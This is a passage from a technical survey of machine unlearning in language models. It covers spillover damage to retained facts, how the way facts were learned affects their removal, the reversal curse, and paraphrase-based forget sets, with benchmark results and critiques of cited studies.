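The reply to the objection is based on privacy. Wu and colleagues consider an adversary who extracts the supporting facts from the model and combines them. If Camila wants to keep her child's identity private, it makes little difference to her whether the model named him or someone deduced his identity from two of its answers. It would not help her to know that a retrained model would have revealed the same facts.

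This reply is weaker if the adversary could find the facts elsewhere. If Camila's marriage and the name of Wyatt's father appear in a public register, removing them from the model does little to protect her. The tests measure how much supporting knowledge a model retains, not how much the model adds to what an adversary could learn from other sources. Wei and colleagues use YAGO to decide what to ask the model, but YAGO also contains the targets, so anyone with the same graph could look them up.

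The right protection also depends on who makes the inference. If the model makes it, a developer can add a filter that blocks the question. That filter does little to stop a person who asks who Camila's husband is in one conversation and who Wyatt's father is in another, because each question is harmless by itself and concerns a fact the model is supposed to keep. To stop that person, the developer has to remove at least one of the two facts, even for users with a good reason to ask.

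## When forgetting spreads to facts that should stay

Deep unlearning deletes some true facts on purpose, to protect one target. Unlearning also damages facts that nobody chose to delete. The same cause can make a model lose those facts and still answer a reworded question about the target, even though the first fault looks like too much forgetting and the second like too little.

### Shared names, sentence patterns and topics

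Training on one question may change the answer to another because the two share a name, a sentence pattern or a topic, even when they are about different facts. Suppose a model is trained to forget how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. A question about the disaster of January 1986 can be about the same fact without using the name. A question about the shuttle's first flight shares the name but not the fact, and one about how many seconds Usain Bolt needed for 100 metres shares only the sentence pattern. If the update affects only questions that name the Challenger, the model will still give the breakup time when asked about the January 1986 disaster, but it will lose the answer about the first flight.

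Even in TOFU, questions about different subjects can be more alike in syntax than questions about the same subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses questions that ask for an author's full name as its targets. Questions asking for other authors' names have a syntactic similarity of 0.45 to these targets, while other questions about the same authors score 0.23.

RMU gives the clearest example of an update tied to a name. Peleg and colleagues used it to make a model forget the Challenger disaster, training on the narrower version of their data, which has only direct questions. They then asked the model ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", such as which American carmaker produces the Challenger. It replied with gibberish to all ten. When they wrote the word in lowercase, it gave plausible answers, including "Dodge" for the carmaker. The two spellings are different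 tokens, so RMU's effect was apparently tied to the capitalized one. This would also explain why the same model revealed most of the facts about the disaster in reply to indirect questions, which leave the name out.

### What SUITE's retained questions revealed

The retain set in the narrower data covered similar accidents and space missions but nothing else about the shuttle Challenger. The table shows the share of retained questions that the three-billion-parameter Llama model answered correctly after training on these data. JensUn++, which Peleg and colleagues developed from JensUn, trains the model to give a natural-sounding refusal.

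| Method | Other facts about the shuttle | Similar events and missions | Same sentence pattern | Shared word | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 44% | 36% | 36% | 70% | 86% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 14% | 6% | 42% | 64% |
| NPO | 16% | 21% | 26% | 58% | 85% |
| PDU | 12% | 24% | 20% | 64% | 87% |
| RMU | 0% | 38% | 34% | 56% | 84% |
| JensUn | 0% | 36% | 24% | 64% | 88% |
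| JensUn++ | 0% | 32% | 36% | 70% | 87% |

Every method severely damaged the facts about the shuttle. Correct answers fell from 11 of 25 to between zero and four, a drop too large to put down to chance even with so few questions. Results in the other columns vary more by method. GradDiff damaged everything, while RMU mostly spared questions that did not contain the name. RMU's 14-point fall on shared words is seven of 50 questions, and the ten "Challenger" questions could account for all seven.

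Testing only on the retain questions used in training would have missed much of this loss. NPO raised the model's score from 28% to 77% on reworded versions of those questions, but lowered it from 36% to 21% on different questions about the same kinds of events. The model had learned the answers in the retain set and lost other knowledge of the same subjects. GradDiff and PDU, which also train on the recorded retain answers, showed the same pattern. JensUn, JensUn++ and RMU instead keep the model close to its original behaviour on the retain set, and they did less damage to its knowledge of similar events.

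Training on the full SUITE data reduced the damage. For the Challenger topic, the average over all retained questions was 51% before unlearning. With GradDiff, it was 24% after the narrower training and 45% after the fuller training. With PDU, it was 40% after the narrower training and 47% after the fuller. NPO's average stayed at about 40%, although the model forgot far more of the target facts after the fuller training. With JensUn++, the model answered 36% of the questions about the shuttle, up from zero after the narrower training.

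Some of the loss was in facts close to the target. Peleg and colleagues also had the Llama model unlearn all four SUITE topics one after another. Its score on facts about the same person or object fell from 44% to between 17% and 39%, depending on the method. On the most distant tiers, it fell from 57% to between 45% and 56%. The score near the target fell least with JensUn++, by about five points. When a Mistral model used JensUn++ to unlearn all four topics at once, that score fell further, from 39% to 23%.

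### Does the sentence pattern matter more than the subject?

Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, had an eight-billion-parameter Llama model forget ten famous people, then compared its answers about three kinds of neighbours: people linked to them, people in the same profession, and unrelated people in questions with the same sentence pattern. Their criteria for linked people, adapted partly from RWKU, required the Wikipedia pages of the linked person and the forgotten person to link to each other.

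To compare patterns, Chang and Lee replaced names and dates with a placeholder and counted the edits needed to turn one question into the other:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer question}}$$

Chang and Lee counted two questions as alike if their similarity was at least 0.75. For example, turning "When was X born?" into "Where was X born?" takes two edits, and the longer question has 17 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 2/17, or about 0.88. The other two kinds of neighbours had to score 0.4 or less against the forget questions.

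They tuned four methods to similar levels of forgetting, without a retain set. The table shows how much of its original score the model lost. The score averages word overlap, similarity in meaning, the probability of the recorded answer, and whether the reply agrees with that answer.

| Method | Linked people | Same profession | Same sentence pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% |
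| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| Refusal training | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| DPO | 76% | 70% | 82% |

Every method lowered scores most on questions with the same pattern. Chang and Lee conclude that syntax may matter more than the subject. They report the same ordering on TOFU, but the TOFU scores in their appendix do not support it. Gradient ascent lowered the model's score by 42% on questions about other authors and by 35% on same-pattern questions. Refusal training and DPO also lowered scores less on same-pattern questions, and NPO lowered both equally.

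Even for the famous people, it is unclear how much of the effect comes from syntax. Two questions with the pattern "When was X born?" also ask for the same kind of fact, so the damage could spread because both are about birth dates rather than because they share wording. Chang and Lee reworded the retained questions to test this, and the difference persisted. After gradient ascent, the model lost 56% on rewordings of same-pattern questions and 49% on rewordings of the others. They take this as a sign that the damage also depends on meaning. Comparing "When was X born?" with "When was X founded?" would help separate the two explanations, since the wording is nearly the same but the kind of fact differs.

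They also found larger losses on same-pattern questions about companies, creative works, fictional characters and products than on those about people. With gradient ascent, the losses were 79% to 84%, compared with 51% for people. This would be surprising if closeness in subject drove the damage. But the model scored lower on these questions to begin with, and the published scores for gradient ascent and NPO are identical in all four groups, which suggests a copying error.

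The choice of retain set also supports their view in practice. Averaged over the four methods, ordinary training on same-pattern questions preserved other such questions about 15 percentage points better than training on the other kinds of neighbours. NPO, however, preserved them slightly better when the retain set covered people in the same profession.

### Forgotten material inside a harmless prompt

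Most retain tests keep harmless questions separate from anything about the target, but users may mix the two. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for such mixed questions, unrelated to the unlearning method of the same name. One of its tests replaces a wrong option in an MMLU question with a term from the forget texts. For example, an algebra question might offer "Mpro", a term from the biology texts, as an answer. The right answer stays the same, so any fall in accuracy comes from the inserted term.

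Accuracy fell from 61% to 50% with RMU but changed by less than one point with gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. Hu and colleagues suggest that the last three methods make forget terms less likely, which only makes a wrong option easier to reject. The RMU result fits the "Challenger" result and comes from a different model and forget topic.

Another test puts a forget question and an unrelated retained question in the same prompt. Hu and colleagues measured how much of the original model's answer to the retained question appeared in the unlearned model's reply. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter with gradient ascent, this overlap fell from 0.31 when the retained question was asked alone to 0.14 in the combined prompt. For RWKU's famous people, it fell from 0.25 to 0.09. These drops probably overstate the damage, because Hu and colleagues give no score for the original model on the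 combined prompts, and a model that answers two questions at once may well say less about each.

The RWKU scores also raise doubts about how selective the unlearning was. With gradient ascent, the overlap with the original model's answers was 0.18 for questions about the people to be forgotten and 0.25 for unrelated questions about subjects such as car brands and sports clubs. With NPO, the figures were 0.11 and 0.19. Hu and colleagues wrote their own retained questions because they thought RWKU's neighbour questions were too closely tied to the targets to be sure that the model should still know the answers. A lower score on RWKU's neighbour questions may therefore partly reflect the loss of facts that some developers would want removed.

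### How damage changes with distance

A sharp division into target and neighbours misses how far damage reaches. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measure it as a curve. If $U(\theta,c)$ is a model's accuracy on topic $c$, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the parameters before and after unlearning, the damage at distance $x$ from the target is

$$R(x) = \text{average of } U(\theta,c) - U(\theta',c) \text{ over all topics } c \text{ at distance } x$$

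They started from 584 topics in the WMDP biology questions, found up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each, and had a language model write five multiple-choice questions per article, for a total of 352,961 questions. They measured distance by comparing vectors that a separate model computed from the articles.

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight methods on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Earlier work had scored the same unlearned models on MMLU and found little loss. All eight methods did the most damage close to the target, and for nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance. The recovery was smooth with ELM, while GradDiff caused a steep loss that persisted at every distance. ELM's curve looked much the same on three other model families, as did RMU's on the one where they tested it. They conclude that the shape of the damage depends mainly on the method.

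Their distances reflect shared names as well as shared meaning. The article nearest to the herbicide Agent Orange is about an album called *Agent Orange*, and the articles on the colour and on blood oranges are also among the nearest seven. The curve therefore can't show whether damage spreads to articles on related subjects or to articles with similar names. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) instead measures distance in the unlearned model's representations and also finds that the retained examples closest to the forget set change most, but this doesn't explain why those examples are close.

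Rinberg and colleagues also found that accuracy fell much more on the original WMDP questions than on generated questions about the same topics. They interpret this as suppression of particular wordings. But the generated questions ask for other facts about each topic, many of them harmless, so a method that selectively removed harmful facts could produce the same difference.

### Lost facts, triggered failures and general damage

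After training on the narrower SUITE data, several models no longer gave 1983 as the year the Challenger first flew. The NPO model gave 1981, the JensUn++ model returned a statement that it could not verify the information, and the GradDiff model produced rambling text about 2011. All three replies score zero but may have different causes.

| Cause | What points to it |
|---|---|
| The model has lost the fact | It fails on every wording, while its fluency and unrelated knowledge are intact |
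| A name or format triggers a refusal or gibberish | The answer returns when the tester removes the trigger |
| The model has general damage | It also fails on questions that have nothing in common with the forget set |

The form of a reply isn't enough to distinguish a trigger from general damage. After unlearning with JensUn, the model answered the question about the first flight by repeating "No", as a broken model might, yet its general knowledge score was slightly higher than before. RMU's gibberish disappeared when "Challenger" was in lowercase. In both cases, a trigger is more likely than general damage. With GradDiff, the lowercase questions still produced poor replies and the general knowledge score fell by 22 points, so a large part of the loss was general.

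A tester can check whether a refusal hides a fact by removing the suspected trigger, for example by describing the shuttle instead of naming it, or by measuring the probability of the right answer directly. Chang and Lee's score includes that probability, but a refusal also lowers the other three parts of the score whether or not the model still knows the answer. The larger losses they found for refusal training and DPO may therefore come partly from refusals spreading to other questions, as happened with refusal training on ORT.

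Testing for general damage requires free writing as well as multiple choice. At the highest learning rate Peleg and colleagues tried for PDU on the full Challenger data, MMLU fell only from 58% to 56%. But the model's replies to ordinary requests scored 18% against the original model's, where 50% means equal quality. BLUR measures the perplexity of replies, which is low when the original model predicts the text well. Gradient ascent on WMDP raised the perplexity of replies to unrelated questions from 1.4 to 108. On Harry Potter, the increase was only from 1.5 to 1.8, so those replies stayed fluent.

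Of the three causes, a lost fact is the hardest to establish, because it requires ruling out the other two and trying several wordings. SUITE applies its worst-case rule only to target facts and uses one wording for each retained test question. A fact the model can still give for one wording in fifteen would therefore count as remembered if it were a target, but probably as lost if it were a neighbour. This is a reasonable way to protect both privacy and usefulness, but it makes the rates for targets and neighbours hard to compare as measures of knowledge.

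### Whether wider forgetting must cost more neighbours

When a developer applies a method more strongly, forgetting and damage usually rise together. In Chang and Lee's tests of DPO, a higher learning rate raised forgetting from 0.60 to 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised the loss on linked people from 49% to 76%. But gradient ascent reached 0.73 with a loss of only 42%, so the amount of forgetting doesn't by itself determine the damage.

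Raising the weight on the retain set can also reduce damage without weakening forgetting. When Peleg and colleagues raised this weight from 0.5 to 5 for NPO on the full Challenger data, the model's average on retained questions rose from 18% to 41%, while the share of target facts it revealed in the worst case stayed at 20%. For GradDiff, moving from the narrower to the fuller data reduced the share of target facts revealed from 16% to 4% and nearly doubled the retained average.

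A short calculation shows when the two goals conflict. Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the loss on a forget question and $g_n$ the gradient of the loss on a neighbour. A small step of gradient ascent, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the neighbour's loss by about $\eta\, g_n \cdot g_f$. If this is positive, the neighbour's answer becomes less likely. A developer can remove the part of the step that causes this:

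$$\text{new step} = \eta\left(g_f - \frac{g_n\cdot g_f}{\|g_n\|^2}\,g_n\right)$$

To a first approximation, the neighbour's loss now stays the same. The forget loss still rises, but only $1-c^2$ times as much as it would have otherwise, where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. At $c=0.6$, the step keeps 64% of its effect on the target. Protecting the neighbour prevents nearly all forgetting only when $c$ is close to 1.

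*Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* uses a similar projection to protect retained examples related to the forget set. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) also adjusts the update so that it does not point against the retain gradient. On WMDP biology, with a simplified version of NPO, this adjustment let the model keep 96% of its original MMLU score, up from 45%, at comparable forgetting.

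Leaving ordinary words out of the forget loss can also reduce damage, since training against "was born in" could affect what the model says about anyone's birth date. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) trained against selected tokens only. The model still forgot the target and kept more of the knowledge it was meant to retain.

Both approaches depend on which retained material a developer tests. The projection protects only neighbours whose gradients resemble those in the retain set, and MMLU mostly covers subjects far from the target. In one experiment in *RA$^2$* (2026), using 512 reference points from retained data instead of 5,000 lowered a score for abilities close to the forgotten material from 42% to 37%, while the MMLU score barely changed.

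## How the way a fact was learned affects how it is forgotten

TOFU teaches a model each fact in a single wording, whereas RWKU makes a model forget people such as Stephen King, whose birth year it may have read in thousands of texts. This difference could affect how widely forgetting generalizes and how much else the model loses. A few studies have tested this by varying how a model learned facts before trying to remove them. They build on research showing that a model can memorize a sentence without being able to use the fact in it.

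### Reciting a biography without answering questions about it

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half, who had appeared only in the biographies.

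A model trained on one biography per person could recite the texts almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time. But it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Using a larger model or making up to 1,350 passes through the biographies didn't solve the problem, but varying the biographies did.

| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
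|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and in different orders | 96.6% |

Reordering the sentences helped more than rewording them. Even with a single biography, the model correctly answered 33% of the questions about the birth date, which always came right after the name.

To explain this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read the facts from the model's internal vectors at several points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier could not identify the employer until just before the text named it. Right after the person's name, its accuracy was about 2%, hardly better than guessing. When the model had been trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, accuracy at that point was nearly 100%.

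They conclude that the first model had linked the employer to all the text before it. In effect, it had learned that someone born on October 2, 1996, who studied communications at MIT, works at Meta. A question that gives only the person's name lacks most of those cues. The second model had linked the employer to the name, which appears in every question about the person.

A model can sometimes answer questions about a fact after seeing it in only one wording. When training mixed the biographies with questions about half of the people from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though it saw only one biography per person. Rewording some people's biographies also improved the answers about everyone else. A model pretrained on the web, which describes many people in many ways, may therefore be able to answer questions about someone who appears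 in only one article.

### Learning a fact in one direction

Rewording a fact doesn't help a model recall it in reverse if every version puts the two halves in the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". They gave each fact in 30 wordings, all with the name first. When a question gave the name, the model produced the right description 50% of the time. When a question gave the description, the model never produced the right name, and assigned it no higher probability than a random name. With facts that put the description first, the model scored 96.7% in the trained direction and 0.1% in reverse.

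In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) again found the reversal curse in models trained only to predict the next token, with reverse accuracy near zero. Training models to restore hidden parts of sentences raised reverse accuracy to between 17% and 100%, depending on the data and the type of model, but only if the hidden parts sometimes included the name that the reverse question asks for. Even then, the model's internal vectors for the two directions were far apart, which suggests that it had stored them separately.

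Changes to the training data can reduce the reversal curse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These sentences contain no information about the reverse direction, but they raised a one-billion-parameter model's success on reverse questions from almost zero to about 50%.

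For real facts, the gap between recall in the original direction and recall in reverse is now fairly small in large models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia that the models could complete in their original context. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning narrowed the gap from nine points to two. Rewording a question without reversing it had no significant effect on any model. A likely reason for the small gap is that pretraining data often state well-known facts in both orders. In a controlled study, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that training on both orders largely removes the gap.

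Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice tests. They conclude that models store the link in both directions but can't always recall it. But a multiple-choice question lists the candidate names, so a model could start from each name and check whether the description fits, using only the direction it had learned.

### From learning to unlearning

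If a model that learns a fact in one form can't always recall it in others, then training against one form may not remove the fact in every form. This is an inference from experiments on learning, none of which removed facts from a model. It is most plausible for facts that a model has read in both directions and may have stored twice, because a forget set with only direct questions could weaken one copy and leave the other. Training with NPO on direct questions about the Challenger facts barely lowered the rate on reverse questions, which fits this inference.

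However, unlearning can affect forms of a fact that learning would not have reached. The model already has the fact when unlearning begins, and training can damage parameters that the model uses to recall the fact in several ways. In the same test, GradDiff suppressed nearly all the reverse answers. Experiments are needed to determine when unlearning spreads this way.

### Teaching a fact in one wording or three

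Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, directly tested how the wording of training texts affects unlearning. They reasoned that training a model on several wordings of a fact might make the fact harder to unlearn, by fixing it more firmly in the model and leaving more to suppress, or easier, by giving it a more orderly internal form.

They fine-tuned three models, with two to seven billion parameters, on the invented families from the deep unlearning study, and also fine-tuned two of them on TOFU's authors. Each fact appeared in either one wording or three. They then made the models unlearn randomly selected facts with gradient ascent or the task-vector method, using wordings that were not in the fine-tuning data. They tested the models on wordings that had appeared in neither stage.

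Wu and colleagues varied the strength of each method and recorded how much of the target and retained knowledge was left at each strength. If $u$ is the remaining share of the target knowledge and $r(u)$ is the share of retained knowledge left at that point, the score is

$$A = \int_0^1 r(u)\,du$$

A score of 1 means the target disappears with no loss of retained knowledge. If both disappear at the same rate, $r(u)=u$ and the score is 0.5. The table averages scores over the two methods and over forget sets with one or three wordings per fact.

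| Facts taught in three wordings | Llama 2, families | Gemma 2, families | Qwen3, families | Llama 2, TOFU | Qwen3, TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Only those to be forgotten | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Only those to be retained | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Rewording only the facts to be forgotten made them harder to remove cleanly, while rewording only the retained facts made removal cleaner. Rewording both also helped, though the gain on Llama 2's family facts was only about 0.01. These effects went in the same direction across models and methods, with few exceptions.

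The second row could reflect repetition alone rather than variety of wording. A fact with three wordings also appeared three times as often during fine-tuning, because the number of passes through the data stayed the same, and no run repeated one wording three times for comparison.

Even the better scores came with heavy losses of the facts the model was meant to retain. When Llama 2 had learned every family fact in three wordings, it gave the right completions an average probability of 0.68 on unseen wordings. Unlearning that lowered this to 0.1 for the target facts also lowered it to between 0.15 and 0.25 for the retained ones. The TOFU scores are harder to interpret because Llama 2 gave unseen wordings of the answers a probability of only 0.12 to 0.16 before unlearning. A model that had never learned about the authors might give them almost as high a probability.

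Unlearning with three wordings of each target fact usually worked better than unlearning with one, but the benefit depended on the method. Averaged over the four ways of teaching the facts, using three wordings raised the task-vector score by about 0.06 on the family facts and about 0.01 on TOFU. For gradient ascent, the gain was 0.02 or less on each dataset.

### When one passage contains both kinds of facts

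Real texts usually state several facts together. The newspaper article about Anna Berg, for example, reported both her diagnosis and her carpentry training. Wu and colleagues imitated this by combining all the facts about a person into one passage, which they taught in three versions. They then tried to remove scattered facts while keeping the rest of each passage.

This almost always failed. Average scores were between 0.47 and 0.55, and a score near 0.5 means the method removes retained facts about as fast as the target facts. When the model had learned the same facts separately in three wordings, average scores were 0.60 to 0.66. GradDiff didn't solve the problem either, scoring between 0.52 and 0.56 on Llama 2's family facts and about 0.47 on its TOFU facts.

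Two changes made removal easier. When the model had to forget everything about certain people, so that no passage mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, average scores were between 0.53 and 0.60. When each fact had its own sentence within the passage, scores for scattered facts rose by about 0.1 on Llama 2 and Gemma 2, but by only 0.03 on Qwen3. Wu and colleagues suspect that shared wording causes the model to learn the facts together, so that training it to forget one also weakens the others. Their test results fit this explanation, but they didn't examine the model's internals.

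The result may also affect comparisons between benchmarks. TOFU's usual task, removing whole authors whose facts the model learned separately, is much easier than removing one sentence's worth of information from an article and keeping the rest. A method that does well on TOFU could therefore fail on Berg's request.

### How often the model saw the fact

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, studied how repeating a fact in training affects unlearning. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies and on questions about half of the people. Among the other half, one group's biographies appeared ten times as often as another's. They then unlearned one kind of fact at a time, such as employers, using only questions and answers about the group chosen for unlearning. Afterward, they tested whether the model could still answer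 the questions and whether it could still complete the biographies.

In the smallest model, gradient ascent reduced the score on questions about employers to below 20% for both frequent and rare biographies. But the model still scored about 20 percentage points higher at completing the frequent biographies than the rare ones. SimNPO gave a similar result. After refusal training, the score for completing biographies stayed at or above 98% for both groups.

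This result supports the inference from learning more directly than the wording experiment does. The model had learned the facts from biographies, and training it against questions left much of its ability to complete those biographies intact. The gap between the two tests grew with model size under gradient ascent, although the largest model had only 210 million parameters. Part of the drop on questions came from a general loss of question-answering ability. In the smallest model, scores on questions about people outside the forget and retain sets fell by 25%, while scores for completing their biographies fell by only 10%.

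Krishnan and colleagues found the same effect of frequency in OLMo 7B, a model whose pretraining data are public. They counted how often the two parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital, occurred within 200 tokens of each other. The frequent facts in each dataset were typically at least 100 times as common as the rare ones. When unlearning reduced the model's other abilities by a similar amount, it lowered scores on reworded questions less for frequent facts than for rare ones. Even when scores for the frequent facts fell, the model still assigned a probability of at least 99% to those facts being true.

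Frequency and variety are hard to separate here too, because the repeated biographies used newly chosen sentence templates, and a well-known capital appears on the web in many wordings and alongside many related facts. The results show that well-represented facts are harder to remove, but they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from repetition of the same statement.

### Fine-tuned facts and pretrained facts

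Wu and colleagues added all their facts by fine-tuning, so their findings about wording and shared passages may not hold for facts from pretraining. Krishnan and colleagues' work on OLMo reduces this uncertainty only for the effect of frequency. Fine-tuned facts may also be easier to remove in general. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge in models that process images as well as text, using real faces and landmarks and invented ones added by fine-tuning. The models lost the fine-tuned knowledge much more quickly during unlearning.

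*Hubble* (2025) presents models with one and eight billion parameters whose developers inserted biographies into the pretraining data up to 256 times. Some models were trained on the same text each time, and others on reworded versions. Unlearning the same biographies from both kinds of model, at equal numbers of insertions, could now separate the effect of varied wording on forgetting from that of repetition.

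## What paraphrases and varied questions in the forget set change

A developer who receives a deletion request can't change how the model learned the fact, but can choose the texts used to unlearn it. The usual forget losses cover only the wordings in the forget set, so adding more wordings is an obvious way to make forgetting generalize. Skow and colleagues did this by translating the forget set. Other methods vary the wording within one language, and a few experiments have measured how much this helps.

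### Generating the variants

The simplest method, which Ji and colleagues used in 2024, adds paraphrases of the original questions and answers to the forget set. For example, the pair "When was Stephen King born?" and "Stephen King was born in 1947" might be paraphrased as "What is Stephen King's year of birth?" and "The novelist's birth year is 1947". Training against both pairs lowers the probability of "1947" after either wording.

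*ReLearn* (2025) also varies the questions, but pairs them with vague answers that stay on the subject and leave out the fact. For King's birth, a vague answer could be "Stephen King was born in the twentieth century". The model learns to give these answers through ordinary training, much as in refusal training. Before training, a verification step checks the generated answers for leaks. This check matters more here than with gradient ascent, because training on an answer that still contained "1947" would teach the model the fact again.

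*From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes BiForget, which prompts the target model, the one that will undergo unlearning, to rephrase each forget text from a different perspective or in a different style while preserving its meaning. For example, "Ron is 16 years old" might become "Ron has already turned sixteen". The original stays in the set, so one round roughly doubles its size. Xu and colleagues argue that the target model's own texts are closer to what it learned than those of a stronger outside model. When three models wrote texts about Harry Potter, the target model's texts were the closest to the subject, but this comparison does not test whether its paraphrases work better.

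To decide when to stop, BiForget converts each text $x_i$ into a vector $h_i$ that represents its meaning and computes the average distance between all $n$ texts:

$$\text{Dist} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(h_i,h_j)\bigr)$$

Generation ends when new texts change this average by less than 0.001, which for TOFU often happens after one round. But a good paraphrase barely changes the meaning, so this rule may stop generation before the wording in the set varies much.

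Xu and colleagues compared TOFU's original forget sets with the extended ones by running the same five unlearning methods on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the p-value of TOFU's statistical test. A low value means the unlearned model differs detectably from the retain-only model. OBLIVIATE, an earlier method from the same group, combines masking with training on another model's outputs.

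| Method | 1% of authors, original → extended | 5% of authors, original → extended | 10% of authors, original → extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.01 → 0.14 | 0.00 → 0.07 | 0.00 → 0.06 |
| GradDiff | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.00 → 0.08 | 0.00 → 0.06 |
| NPO | 0.27 → 0.33 | 0.04 → 0.10 | 0.09 → 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.00 → 0.07 | 0.00 → 0.07 |
| OBLIVIATE | 0.08 → 0.92 | 0.05 → 0.21 | 0.81 → 0.82 |

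Every p-value rose, and the score for retained abilities fell by at most 0.02. However, a p-value doesn't measure the amount of forgetting, and a modest shift in the model's answers can change it a lot. The test also uses the original questions, so it doesn't show whether the model forgets under new wordings. Doubling the set also doubles the number of training steps unless the developer halves the number of passes.

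### Relearning from questions that share only a sentence pattern

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives a more specific reason to vary the questions. Further training on harmless data can bring back facts that a model has unlearned. Hu and colleagues had found that more of the facts returned when the data were closer to the forgotten topic. But their datasets differed in size, so the models trained for different numbers of steps. With equal numbers of steps, most of the advantage of closer data disappeared. When the forgotten topic was Harry Potter, filler text in mock Latin brought back about as much as text about the books.

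The paper then tested whether sentence patterns explain the recovery better. A seven-billion-parameter Llama model unlearned ten TOFU authors. Each test question gave an author's place and date of birth, such as Kuwait City in 1956, and asked for the full name. The researchers further trained copies of the unlearned model on either other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, or questions asking for the full names of different authors. The second set shared the sentence pattern with the test but none of the people.

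In one comparison, the model still gave none of the forgotten names after 47 training steps on other questions about the same authors, but it gave 80% of them after 23 steps on name questions about different authors. The pattern was similar for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. Each percentage is based on only about ten names, but the difference is large.

A second experiment, on a biochemistry article, separates the effects of pattern and topic less well. The researchers replaced only the facts in the article's sentences with unrelated words, and training on the altered sentences restored nearly all the forgotten answers. But the sentences still named the enzyme the article was about, so the name could have helped as much as the pattern.

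To find out what unlearning had changed, the researchers divided each recorded answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. As gradient ascent continued, the loss on the template grew faster than the loss on the name. When the researchers included the template in the prompt, the model completed it with the right name in about 90% of cases, even though it had largely stopped giving the name when asked the question alone. Much of the apparent forgetting therefore occurred because the model could not begin the answer.

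The remedy, syntactic diversification, has three steps:

1. GPT-4o writes several paraphrases of each forget question with different sentence structures.
2. The researchers discard paraphrases that change the meaning.
3. They also discard paraphrases that are too similar to one another.

For instance, the Kuwait question becomes a statement that a future author was born there in September 1956, followed by "do you know who it was?" The answer is worded as before in the published examples, so the effect comes from varying the questions.

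After 25 steps of gradient ascent on the varied questions, supplying the template still brought back 30% of the names, but in later checks it brought back none. After 50 steps, further training on name questions about other authors no longer restored the names. The model's answers about retained authors also stayed closer to the recorded answers, with a word overlap of 0.41, compared with 0.10 after training on the original questions. The paper attributes this to faster forgetting, which requires fewer damaging steps. The shared pattern may also matter, because questions about retained authors' names use it too.

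Even so, the model gave the recorded answers about retained authors an average probability of only 0.06. Syntactic diversification made gradient ascent less destructive but still left the model badly damaged.

### The same method with and without paraphrases

Adding wordings to the forget set usually also adds training, which can itself increase forgetting. Singh and colleagues controlled for this on their LPF questions about historical events by giving a three-billion-parameter Llama model the same number of training examples in two separate runs. One run made 60 passes through a single wording of each question, and the other made 10 passes through the original and five paraphrases. The test questions used separate paraphrases.

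| Method | Worst-case forget rate, one wording | Worst-case forget rate, six wordings | Retained questions answered, one wording | Retained questions answered, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0% | 2% | 49% | 47% |
| NPO | 3% | 6% | 14% | 45% |
| SimNPO | 29% | 32% | 45% | 50% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 50% | 56% |

Before unlearning, the model revealed 76% of the target facts and answered 60% of the retained questions. Paraphrases did not improve forgetting for any of these four methods. For three of them, the worst-case rate was two or three points higher, which is two or three facts out of 100.

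RMU seems to be an exception, since its rate fell from 19% to 12%. But the paper reports the same scores for RMU's paraphrase run and for a run without paraphrases at a higher learning rate. The paraphrase scores may be an error, so they are poor evidence that paraphrases help RMU.

The clearest benefit was with NPO, where the model retained more than three times as much knowledge. Singh and colleagues also paraphrased the retain set in these runs, which is a more likely cause than paraphrasing the forget set. Sixty passes through one wording of the retained answers could teach the model to recite them without preserving its answers to other questions.

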